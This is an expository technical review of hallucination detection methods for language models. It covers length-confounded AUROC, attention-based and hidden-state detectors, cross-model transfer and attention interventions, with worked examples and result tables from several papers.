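A detector that gives longer answers higher scores would then seem to catch errors in answers that are actually correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a bias shared by the labels and the detector systematically distorts AUROC rankings. Random labelling mistakes add noise and can pull every AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favour any detector. Mistakes that correlate with a detector's score can raise or lower its AUROC, and collecting more data does not remove the distortion.

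They tested this with eight uncertainty estimation methods, seven correctness measures, four models and four question-answering datasets. The ranking of the detectors changed with the correctness measure. Length alone was competitive under measures based on shared words or on similarity between text vectors, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. Four people also checked each of 450 answers, and their judgments agreed best with the language-model judges. Binkowski and colleagues used such a judge for most of their SinkProbe tests, so this kind of bias is less likely there.

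*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that simple rules based on answer length can match complex detectors under standard automatic evaluation. Janiak and Binkowski also worked on LapEigvals, so this criticism comes partly from people who build attention-based detectors.

Even with a better judge, a benchmark can mislead if its false answers really are longer than the true ones or differ from them in some other superficial way. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a baseline that uses only text similarity, without the model's internals, and it achieved near-perfect detection on widely used benchmarks. They then compared 22 detectors on 12 models and six collections of text while controlling for such superficial differences, and most of the established detectors performed near chance. The consistent exceptions were two trained probes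 that use the internal vectors of upper layers rather than attention maps.

### Length-controlled AUROC

Dahlem and colleagues control for length by comparing bad answers only with good answers of similar length. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the answers by length and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores.
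3. Calculate the AUROC within each bin.
4. Average these AUROCs, weighting each bin by its number of bad-good pairs.

If bin $b$ has $B_b$ bad answers and $G_b$ good ones, the result is

$$\text{AUROC}_{LC} = \frac{\sum_b B_b G_b\,\text{AUROC}_b}{\sum_b B_b G_b}.$$

This small example has two bins. All answers within a bin have the same length, so the second step changes nothing.

| Answers | Scores of good answers | Scores of bad answers | Pairs in which the bad answer scores higher |
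|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Long | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 2 of 3 |

Without length control, the bad answer scores higher in 13 of 16 bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. In nine of those 13 pairs, the bad answer is long and the good one is short, so ranking by length alone would give the same result. Among answers in the same length bin, the bad answer scores higher in four of six pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.67. The score contains some information beyond length, but much less than one would infer from the AUROC of 0.81.

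The weighting matters on HaluEval because some bins contain hardly any good answers and others hardly any bad ones. A bin with 99 bad answers and one good one contributes 99 pairs, while a bin with 50 of each contributes 2,500. The result therefore depends mostly on answers of medium length. Dahlem and colleagues warn that even after this correction, the HaluEval results are the most confounded of the three. The relation between score and length within a bin may not be fully linear, and length may be linked to other differences, such as writing style.

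### How much signal remained

Dahlem and colleagues tested their transport statistics by forced scoring of true and false answers supplied by the benchmarks. The results are therefore only indirect evidence on whether a contradiction inside a model leads it to produce bad output.

Their main grid covers GPT-2, Pythia-160M, BERT and Flan-T5, all small or fairly old models. Flan-T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The decoder has self-attention over its own tokens and cross-attention over the encoder's tokens, and the researchers tested both. This gives 15 combinations of attention type and dataset.

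The tests covered three "capacity" measures, which describe how easily information can pass through the attention network. Two are average conductances, one over the quarter of heads with the highest values and one over the quarter with the lowest. The third is the spread of the second singular value, $\sigma_2$, across layers.

Controlling for length lowered the AUROC of some statistics by up to 0.28. The drop was 0.13 for conductance in Pythia on HaluEval and about 0.09 for measures based on the model's internal vectors, while the AUROC for the entropy of next-token predictions hardly changed. After length control, the main reported AUROC range for the capacity measures is 0.62 to 0.84. The table gives results for the spread of $\sigma_2$, one of the strongest measures.

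| Attention maps | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| BERT | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Flan-T5, cross-attention | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Flan-T5, decoder self-attention | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The headline range makes these results look stronger than they are. The best of the three capacity measures reached 0.62 in only seven of the 15 combinations. AttentionScore, which uses only the diagonal of each map, beat all three in about half of the combinations, although many of the differences were within the margin of error.

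Newer models gave similar results on HaluEval. Conductance and the spread of $\sigma_2$ had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79 in five models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and LLaMA families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the largest, a trained probe that combined all three capacity measures had AUROCs of 0.72 on HaluEval, 0.61 on TruthfulQA and 0.55 on MedHallu. The signal is therefore still present in larger models, but it is strongest on HaluEval, where length is the most serious problem.

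The spread of $\sigma_2$ is one of the few statistics in this literature that involve several layers at once. But its good results are weak evidence for the claim about cross-layer agreement, because two layers can have the same $\sigma_2$ while attending to different tokens. It is also unclear from the published AUROCs whether $\sigma_2$ varied more or less between layers for hallucinated answers, since the researchers chose the direction separately for each result.

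Average attention entropy, the most familiar measure of scatter, was almost useless. On HaluEval, its mean differed between true and false answers by only 0.04 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.51, while the difference for conductance was 2.6 standard deviations. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of conductance because it doesn't control for length, which alone separates the HaluEval answers about as well as conductance does. It still shows that average entropy detects very little even when the two groups of answers differ greatly.

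Conductance may mostly reflect how much attention each token receives. To test this, Dahlem and colleagues compared the real maps with randomised ones in which each token received the same total attention as in the real map. A statistic that depends only on these totals should lose its signal when measured relative to the randomised maps. The AUROC for conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, while the AUROC for $\sigma_2$ was still 0.72 to 0.80. Conductance therefore resembles the sink scores behind SinkProbe, which also measure attention received. $\sigma_2$ seems to contain additional information about which tokens attend to which.

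They also tested whether their measure of asymmetry, which they introduced to address orientation blindness, improved detection. Its spread across heads and layers had a length-controlled AUROC of 0.53 to 0.63 in most combinations. The AUROC reached 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.78 for Flan-T5's decoder on HaluEval, but the Pythia result did not recur in the newer models. Adding asymmetry to a probe with the three capacity measures raised the AUROC by 0.012 on average, so leaving it out makes little difference in practice.

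### Low conductance on one benchmark, high on another

The direction of the signal reversed between datasets. When Dahlem and colleagues divided the answers into thirds by conductance, the lowest third contained 47.5% of the hallucinations on HaluEval, while the highest third contained 45.1% on MedHallu. On TruthfulQA, each third contained roughly 33%, as would be expected if conductance were unrelated to hallucination.

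They had argued that conductance could indicate a fault at either extreme, a bottleneck when low and attention spread too thinly when high. The reversal fits this theory, but the theory did not predict which benchmark would show which fault. In Pythia, hallucinated answers had conductance 2.6 standard deviations lower on HaluEval but only 0.3 higher on MedHallu, again without length control.

Most measures performed near chance on TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest that errors caused by missing knowledge may leave no trace in attention, or that answers with a median of 10 tokens are too short for these statistics. The second explanation is not very convincing, because HaluEval gave the strongest results with even shorter answers (a median of 7 tokens). Another possibility is that TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ less in superficial ways, since length alone hardly separates them.

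Dahlem and colleagues handle the reversal by reporting the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. This is a reasonable way to test whether a statistic contains any information, but it uses the test labels to choose the direction, so no result can fall below 0.5. For a useless score tested on 50 good and 50 bad answers, the adjustment raises the average AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.55. With 618 answers, as in the MedHallu test, it adds only about 0.02, though the increase will be larger for the best of several measures.

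Low conductance is a sign of hallucination on HaluEval, but the relationship reverses on MedHallu, so a detector that kept the HaluEval direction would have an AUROC of 0.39 there instead of 0.61. Users therefore need labelled examples from their own task to set the direction and the alarm threshold, and the researchers recommend 50 to 100.

A handful of labelled examples is not enough because the measured AUROC is too noisy. Suppose a score's true AUROC is 0.60, and half the labelled examples are good and half are bad. The measured AUROC would fall below 0.5 roughly 30% of the time with 10 examples, about 11% of the time with 50, and about 4% of the time with 100.

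Conductance kept the same direction in all length bins in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the other 5, a rule that worked for short answers could be backwards for long ones, so even 100 examples may not be enough to determine the direction for every answer.

Thresholds also depend on the model, because a value that is unusual for one model may be ordinary for another. Conductance across a division between earlier and later tokens never falls below 1/5 when attention is perfectly even. In real models, it fell below 1/5 in 18% to 19% of heads in GPT-2, 45% to 63% in Pythia-160M and 80% to 82% in Flan-T5's decoder.

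### The amount and the shape of attention on an image

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether orderly attention indicates a reliable answer, but in models that read images. It examines the assumption that an answer is trustworthy when attention focuses on the relevant part of the picture. It tests LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL on questions about whether objects are present, how many there are and where they are.

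For each answer, the study counted the clusters of attention on the image, measured the attention's spatial entropy and tracked how that entropy changed from layer to layer. Across more than 50,000 samples, these measures had almost no relation to correctness, with correlations such as 0.001. Agreement between several sampled answers to the same question had a much stronger correlation with accuracy, at 0.429, and when all the samples agreed, the answer was correct more than 90% of the time.

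This is strong evidence against a simple rule that focused attention means a correct answer, but weaker evidence that attention contains no signal. A correlation coefficient measures only a consistent upward or downward trend. If errors accompany scattered attention on one task and concentrated attention on another, as the conductance results suggest, the two effects could cancel out. The change in entropy across layers also does not show whether the layers attend to the same region.

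Mann and colleagues also found that attention was causally necessary for the models to perform well. A model cannot answer a question about a picture if no information from the picture reaches the answer, but it can attend to the right region and still misinterpret it.

An earlier result was much more favourable to attention. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, ignored the shape of attention and measured how much of it went to the image. For each head, they added up the weights from a word in the caption to all the image tokens. They averaged this sum over heads and added the averages for layers 5 to 18:

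$$S = \sum_{l=5}^{18}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}} A^{(l,h)}_{j}.$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}_{j}$ is the weight on image token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. If 40% of a word's attention goes to the image in every head, the word's score over these 14 layers is 5.6, whether that attention falls on one object or is spread across the whole picture.

LLaVA-1.5-7B described 2,000 photographs, and its descriptions contained 4,397 mentions of real objects and 1,842 of invented ones. The models gave more attention to the image when they named real objects, and the score had an AUROC of up to 0.74. This was about 9 points higher than a confidence measure based on the image tokens' internal vectors.

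These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. A caption can mention a television that isn't there because the model draws too little on the image, while a wrong count can come from attention that covers the image well. The amount of attention is also closer to the lookback ratio than to coherence, because it measures how much the model uses its source, regardless of the pattern of that use.

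However, position could account for part of the 0.74 AUROC. Invented objects tend to appear late in a caption, when attention is shared between the image and more text. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens. If attention were spread evenly, the image would receive 92% of it after 50 text tokens but only 74% after 200. The AUROC pools objects from all positions, so it does not separate this effect from a failure to attend to the image. A fairer comparison would match real and invented objects by position, much as length-controlled AUROC matches answers by length.

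Jiang and colleagues also show maps in which different heads attend to different objects while the model writes an invented word. This is closer to fragmented attention, meaning disagreement between heads, but selected maps are weaker evidence than the measured score.

### Agreement between layers in translation

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) directly measured agreement between layers in good and bad machine translations. An earlier paper, *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022), had detected hallucinated translations from cross-attention in the last decoder layer. The 2026 paper extended the analysis to all six decoder layers of a German-to-English model, using 3,414 translations with human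 labels, of which 324 were hallucinated and 2,882 had no labelled error.

Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least total work needed to turn one row of attention into another, where work is the amount of attention moved times the distance it travels. If one layer puts all its attention on word 3 and a second puts it all on word 4, the distance is 1. If the second layer puts it all on word 30 instead, the distance is 27. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\ln 2$ in both cases, because it does not depend on how far apart the words are.

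The average distance between layers was 0.055 for hallucinated translations and 0.059 for correct ones. The layers agreed slightly more when the translation was hallucinated, contrary to the claim about coherence. The difference was statistically significant but tiny compared with the typical distance between the third and sixth layers, which is about 0.13. The researchers averaged attention over all heads and all generated words before comparing layers, which could hide disagreements about individual words.

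Other measurements suggest why the layers agree. In the worst hallucinations, which have no support in the source sentence, the decoder keeps attending most to the same source word, whereas in a correct translation its attention moves through the sentence. The average distance between one step's attention and the next was 0.082 for hallucinated translations and 0.124 for correct ones. Consistent attention is a symptom of failure here because translating correctly requires attending to different words.

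Onyshchuk and colleagues also compared several detectors. The table gives their AUROCs for three types of hallucination.

| Detector | No support in the source | Mostly unsupported | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from even attention, all layers | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Distance from even attention, last layer | 0.750 | 0.461 | 0.374 |
| Repeated focus on the same source word, all layers | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
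| Distance from attention in correct translations, all layers | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |

The last layer's signal is reversed for two of the three types of hallucination. Its attention is always more concentrated than that of the other layers, but for these two types it is slightly less concentrated than in correct translations. Averaging over all layers would mix this signal with the others.

Even where distance from evenly spread attention detects hallucinations well, it is unclear whether a high or low distance should be the warning sign. The formula's description treats a low distance as the warning sign, but hallucinated translations had a higher distance on average, at 0.296 compared with 0.249. An AUROC of 0.937 for unsupported translations therefore probably requires treating concentrated attention as the warning sign.

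The most stable detector compares each translation's attention with that of four correct translations of similar length. This partly controls for length and avoids having to decide whether concentrated or scattered attention is bad. However, the method requires a collection of known correct translations, and it detects unusual attention rather than incoherent attention.

The method largely failed on summaries. Onyshchuk and colleagues applied it to 1,116 summaries of news articles from two collections and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. The method scored 57.2% on one collection and 57.6% on the other, where guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against a source, scored 69.9% and 74.3%.

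Their explanation is that an unfaithful summary can draw on the right words but misstate what they mean. A model might attend to "profits fell" while writing that profits rose. The attention map would look much like that of a correct sentence, so a measure of where attention goes is unlikely to catch the error.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

A detector that recognises incoherence itself should work on models it was not trained on. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested them on the third, with each family held out in turn. The tests covered eight models and seven benchmarks, including quiz questions, mathematics, programming and tool calls.

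LapEigvals had an average AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, and three trained probes on internal vectors did hardly better. When the researchers kept the model and changed only the benchmark, the trained detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68. They had learned something about errors, but it was specific to the model they were trained on.

This failure is not very surprising for LapEigvals. Its probe may learn that a high value in head 3 of layer 5 is a bad sign, but that head may have an entirely different function in another model. The failure shows that the learned weights do not transfer, though models may still share a pattern that a detector could find if it did not depend on how heads are numbered.

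Deng and colleagues' detector, CHORD, averaged 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the best rival, which needs no training. CHORD uses the tokens' internal vectors, not attention maps from the model under test. It divides the vectors of selected tokens and layers into blocks, and a small network learns from the relations between all the blocks. Training repeatedly holds out one model and favours changes that also improve detection on it.

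This design can test how much comparing layers contributes. Removing information about relations between layers lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.76. Removing relations between tokens, or between blocks of the same vector, lowered it by about the same amount. In a simpler experiment with fixed formulas instead of learned relations, features that compared layers transferred worst, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.60. Features that compared tokens reached 0.62 to 0.67, and a combination of all three kinds reached 0.69 to 0.73.

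Comparisons between layers therefore seem to help most when combined with other information, at least for internal vectors. Successful transfer does not show that CHORD detects contradiction. If wrong answers have a similar style in every model family, a detector could transfer by recognising that style.

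## Interventions on attention and signals elsewhere in the network

A detector can transfer to new models and tasks even if attention does not contribute to the errors. Unusual attention might cause a wrong answer, it might be a by-product of a fault elsewhere in the network, or a hard question might cause both the unusual attention and the wrong answer. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for SinkProbe is only correlational. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change the attention weights and see how the output changes.

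### Whether different attention can give the same answer

The best-known experiments of this kind are older than most large language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions so that each word's vector also depends on the surrounding words. A single attention layer mixes these vectors, and the network uses the result to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive.

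Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one test, they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. In another, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The predictions often hardly changed. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", but the network's estimated probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and substitute weights came close to its maximum of 0.69 nats.

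Changing the attention weights can have little effect on a prediction when the word vectors would each give nearly the same prediction alone. Suppose a review has three words whose vectors, taken alone, would give it a 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011 chance of being positive. Any weighted average of the three then gives a prediction between 0.009 and 0.011. A BiLSTM can easily produce such vectors because each one includes information from the rest of the text.

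Jain and Wallace also compared attention with how sensitive the prediction was to each word and how much it changed when they deleted the word. On film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between attention and sensitivity was 0.37. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network, where each word's vector depended on that word alone. Even among the BiLSTMs, shifting attention did change the prediction in some cases. This happened when a network inferred from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

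Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the substitute weights did not come from any actual network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for substitutes separately for each text, which left them a great deal of freedom in choosing the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one explanation of a prediction is not wrong merely because another exists.

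They first checked whether the networks needed attention. On a set of news articles, a BiLSTM with equal attention weights on every word had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for ordinary attention, so that task could not settle the dispute. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies between runs. It varied a lot for one class of the diabetes data, so the substitute weights there are less remarkable.

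Next, they trained one "adversary" network per dataset to match the original predictions while attending differently, with considerable success. On IMDb, the adversary's attention differed from the original by an average of 0.615 nats, but its F1 score was about the same (0.905 versus 0.902). On the diabetes task, its attention diverged by 0.646 nats and its F1 score fell to 0.690.

Finally, they tested whether the weights contained useful information about the words. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and made it combine the words using weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores.

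| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped the simple network on every task, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four. Trained attention is therefore not arbitrary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's finding of weak correlations, and they confirm that networks with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions. This is still a problem for a coherence statistic, because two networks that are right and wrong on nearly the same texts could get quite different scores.

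Later work leaves the dispute open. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that an adversary trained to copy another network's predictions also has to copy its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards similar attention. This training may therefore miss other attention patterns that would give the same predictions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training did not produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be easiest to change without changing the prediction in simple classification, where the output is one number.

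Current language models are harder to test this way, since changing the attention in one layer also changes what all later layers receive. Mu and colleagues halved LLaMA3-8B's average benchmark performance by copying attention between layers, which suggests that its attention weights are not freely interchangeable. But the experiment measured general ability, and a model can lose ability without becoming more prone to fabrication.

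### Editing attention to reduce hallucination

Even a successful edit leaves the cause of the original error uncertain. Suppose a prompt says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but a model answers "Sydney" because an MLP supplies the wrong fact. Doubling the attention to the prompt might correct the answer even though the original attention was normal. The edit shows that attention can influence the answer. To show that attention caused the error, researchers would also need to find a fault in the original attention and show that the improvement comes from repairing that fault.

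DeCoRe, a method for text models, disables certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, in a copy of the model, then amplifies the difference between the original model's predictions and the copy's. It relies on these heads working properly, so it does not test whether their attention has gone wrong. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) tested DeCoRe on TruthfulQA in *Listen to the Layers*, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the answers. A refusal in this test is the answer "I have no comment", which usually counts as truthful.

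| Model | Truthful, all answers: ordinary / DeCoRe | Refusals: ordinary / DeCoRe | Truthful, without refusals: ordinary / DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% / 68.5% | 13.5% / 33.8% | 60.7% / 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.8% / 69.5% | 20.3% / 34.5% | 66.1% / 55.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.5% / 71.5% | 6.0% / 47.3% | 54.8% / 46.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 69.0% / 71.3% | 22.5% / 55.3% | 60.0% / 49.2% |

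DeCoRe seems to improve three of the four models, but only because they refuse to answer more often. When the models do answer, all four are less truthful than before. Disabling the heads clearly affects what the models write, but these results give little reason to think it repairs the cause of their errors.

Researchers have intervened directly on attention weights more often in models that read images. Many blame hallucination in these models on too little attention to the image, and multiply that attention to compensate. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (Lu, Suo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Multiplying the attention on its own helped little and sometimes made results worse. PAI, a leading method of this kind, got most of its improvement from contrastive decoding, the general technique of comparing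 two sets of predictions that DeCoRe also uses. This is fairly direct evidence against the view that hallucination results simply from too little attention to the image.

Lu and colleagues describe two patterns in the errors. In the first, the model attends to the right part of the image but misidentifies what is there, which is another case of a wrong answer with an attention map that looks right. For example, a model asked about a bench and then about a chair attended to the same place both times, where there was only a bench. In the second, attention stays too concentrated on a small, irrelevant patch.

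Their own method, FLASH, treats the image patches as a grid and rewrites the numbers on that grid as a sum of slow and fast waves, much as Qi and colleagues did for text. It makes two edits:

- It weakens the fast waves in the attention scores before softmax, so that attention varies more smoothly between neighbouring patches.
- It strengthens the fast waves in the value vectors, to preserve fine detail.

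After each edit, the method rescales the result to the original overall size. By default, it edits only heads that seem to process the image. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B. AMBER tests image descriptions, and its column gives the share that contain a hallucination.

| Edit | POPE accuracy | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.61% | 30.50% |
| Attention scores only | 85.38% | 25.25% |
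| Value vectors only | 85.55% | 25.50% |
| Both | 85.70% | 25.00% |
| Both, in all heads | 85.69% | 25.25% |

The attention-score edit comes close to testing whether jumpy attention causes errors, since it removes some of the jumps and reduces hallucinations. But editing only the value vectors works about as well, and it leaves the edited layer's attention weights unchanged. Combining the edits adds very little, which suggests they don't repair separate faults. The results also barely change whether or not FLASH picks out the heads that process the image.

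The edits also helped little on another set of image descriptions, called CHAIR. The share with an invented object fell only from 48.1% to 47.5%, and in a different model, Shikra, it rose slightly. Lu and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the edits for each model. A more demanding test would add jumps to the attention behind correct answers, check whether errors appear, and compare the results with those of equally large edits that don't make the attention jumpier.

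### CoCoA and disagreement between hidden states

If layers do conflict when a model is wrong, the conflict might be easier to find in the tokens' vectors than in attention. Researchers usually call a token's residual-stream vector at a given layer its hidden state. CoCoA, the method that Subbalakshmi and colleagues propose, measures how much hidden states disagree between layers and uses the result to choose what the model writes. It works as follows:

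1. Where several next tokens are reasonably likely, let the model continue from each one, which gives several candidate spans of text.
2. For each span, average the hidden states of its tokens in each layer.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between each layer's average and the next layer's, using only the middle third of the network.
4. Prefer spans that are likely and have low disagreement.

If $H_j$ is the average hidden state in layer $j$, and the middle third consists of the $N$ layers from $m$ to $n$, the disagreement is

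$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\bigl(1 - \cos(H_j, H_{j+1})\bigr).$$

The main version of CoCoA then picks the span with the highest value of $(1 + \alpha D)\ln p$, where $p$ is the span's probability and $\alpha$ controls the penalty for disagreement, $D$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. A span containing "Sydney" has a probability of 0.40 and a disagreement of 0.6, while one containing "Canberra" has a probability of 0.35 and a disagreement of 0.3. Their scores are −1.47 and −1.36, so CoCoA chooses "Canberra" although it was less likely.

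CoCoA is closer to the original claim than most attention statistics because it compares layers and counts disagreement between them as bad from the start. It improved Llama-3-8B considerably on TruthfulQA, but much of the improvement remained in an ablation with $\alpha$ set to 0, where the method still chooses between spans but ignores disagreement.

| Llama-3-8B, without refusals | Truthful | Informative | Product of the two |
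|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 60.7% | 65.9% | 40.0% |
| Spans, no disagreement penalty | 71.9% | 72.2% | 51.9% |
| Spans, with the penalty ($\alpha = 1$) | 73.7% | 82.6% | 60.8% |

Choosing between whole spans accounts for about 11 of the 13 percentage points gained in truthfulness. The penalty adds less than 2 and mainly makes the answers more informative. We would expect it to improve truthfulness more if disagreement between layers were a strong sign of falsehood.

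The choice of layers also matters. With refusals counted, the product of truthfulness and informativeness was 48.1% when CoCoA measured disagreement over the middle third of the network, 42.8% when it used all layers, and 42.2% with no disagreement penalty. Using all layers therefore helped very little. One likely reason is that hidden states have to change as the model works. When a layer adds a correct fact to a token's vector, it changes the vector's direction, and CoCoA counts this as disagreement.

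On Llama-3-8B, 73.7% of CoCoA's non-refusal answers were truthful, compared with 55.1% of DeCoRe's. DeCoRe intervenes on attention heads, so this result does not compare CoCoA with an attention-based detector. On Qwen-2.5-14B and 32B, however, CoCoA slightly lowered the product when refusals were counted, though it raised it when they were excluded.

### ICR Probe, DRIFT and Cross-Layer Attention Probing

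People sometimes group CoCoA with other methods whose names or descriptions suggest a comparison between layers, but these methods measure different things. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, compare attention with hidden states *within* each layer. They want to know whether a layer changes a token's vector mainly by drawing on other tokens or mainly through its MLP. If $\Delta x$ is the change that the layer makes to the vector, and $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, they calculate how far the change points towards each token:

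$$p_j = \frac{\Delta x \cdot x_j}{\|x_j\|}.$$

Softmax turns these numbers into a distribution over tokens. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between this distribution and the layer's attention, averaged over heads and restricted to the most-attended tokens. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the change, and a high score as a sign that the MLP did.

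The interpretation is a little too simple, because attention passes on value vectors, not hidden states. Suppose the MLP does nothing and a head attends only to token A, whose hidden state is (1, 0), while token B's is (0, 1). If the head's learned matrices turn A's hidden state into (0, 1), the change points towards B. The ICR score is then 0.37 nats, compared with 0.10 if the head had passed on A's hidden state unchanged.

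The score may still be useful for detection. In Qwen2.5, it followed a stable pattern on four datasets, starting low, peaking around layers 10 to 15 and falling after layer 20. New texts can be compared with this normal profile. On HaluEval, the score from layer 11 alone had an AUROC of 0.77. The full detector, a small trained network that takes one averaged score per layer, reached 0.73 to 0.84 across three models and four datasets.

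Zhang and colleagues also tested LLM-Check, the method that introduced AttentionScore, which had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58. The gap between LLM-Check and the ICR detector is limited evidence about attention, because LLM-Check needs no training and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a hidden-state method, so they may not have used its attention version. SAPLMA, a trained probe that reads hidden states directly, is a better comparison. The ICR detector beat SAPLMA in ten of twelve tests but lost on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 (0.77 against 0.82) and Llama-3 (0.73 against 0.77). Adding attention to hidden states may therefore help, though the two detectors differ in other ways.

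In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict, from the hidden states of a single intermediate layer, whether the model's answer will be correct. The method does not measure how hidden states change between layers, although its name stands for "Detecting Representational Inconsistencies for Factual Truthfulness". They suspect that signs of uncertainty are present in intermediate layers but disappear near the output, where choosing a word no longer requires them.

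With Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.94 with access to the answer and 0.87 with access to only the question. The rival methods, none of which used attention maps, scored 0.87 at best. One of them was semantic entropy, which checks whether several sampled answers agree. The researchers picked the best layer for each test, which probably inflates the scores of all the methods that involve choosing a layer. With the layer fixed and access to only the question, most AUROCs on unfamiliar datasets were still between 0.72 and 0.88.

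DRIFT's question-only result resembles van Dijk's finding that attention to the prompt can predict errors, but DRIFT's AUROC is higher. Neither result can reflect a contradiction in the answer, so DRIFT must be detecting something else, such as how familiar the subject is to the model.

Cross-Layer Attention Probing uses a language model's hidden states, not its attention maps. The "attention" in its name refers to a small network trained to process those states. Its results are therefore not evidence for or against using cross-layer agreement in attention as a detector.

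### Choosing a layer automatically

When a detector reads only one layer, choosing that layer has proved difficult. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each layer of several models. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied considerably between models and datasets.

They tried several criteria for finding the best layer without fully testing every candidate, but none worked consistently. Some were based on the geometry of the hidden states, such as how many independent directions they occupy or how sharply they turn from one token to the next. Others were based on the probe's early training, such as its error after a single run or the size and consistency of its gradients.

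One of them, intrinsic dimension, led to a better idea. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points. For example, points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire bends through three-dimensional space. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension was unreliable because there were often two peaks, one in the intermediate layers and a higher one near the output. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier peak reflects meaning and the later one word choice.

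Their new criterion, FEPoID, selects the first peak in intrinsic dimension unless the values after it rise steadily to a higher level within a set number of layers. Suppose eight layers have intrinsic dimensions of 8, 10, 9, 12, 15, 13, 11 and 17, and the window is three layers. FEPoID skips the peak at layer 2 because the next three values rise steadily from 9 to 15. It selects layer 5 because the values after it fall to 11 before rising to 17 at layer 8.

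Wang and colleagues report that FEPoID consistently finds the best layer or one close to it. They designed it after seeing how intrinsic dimension behaved in their experiments, so others need to test it. They also found that using the hidden state at the end of the first sentence worked better than using the one at the end of the whole answer, where repetition and changes of subject add noise. This change also improved every rival detector they tried, which suggests that some published comparisons depend on where in the text each detector is applied.

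### Where a signal for contradiction arises

The most relevant comparison between attention and hidden states uses texts with deliberate contradictions. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from O'Neill's work on attention-based attribution, introduced a set of 2,000 short stories called ContraTales. Each story opens with a clear fact, and some end with a sentence that contradicts it. In one, a bald man goes for a haircut. A separate "observer" model reads the whole story, and a linear probe takes the observer's hidden state at the final full stop as input. This is forced scoring, since the observer did not write the stories.

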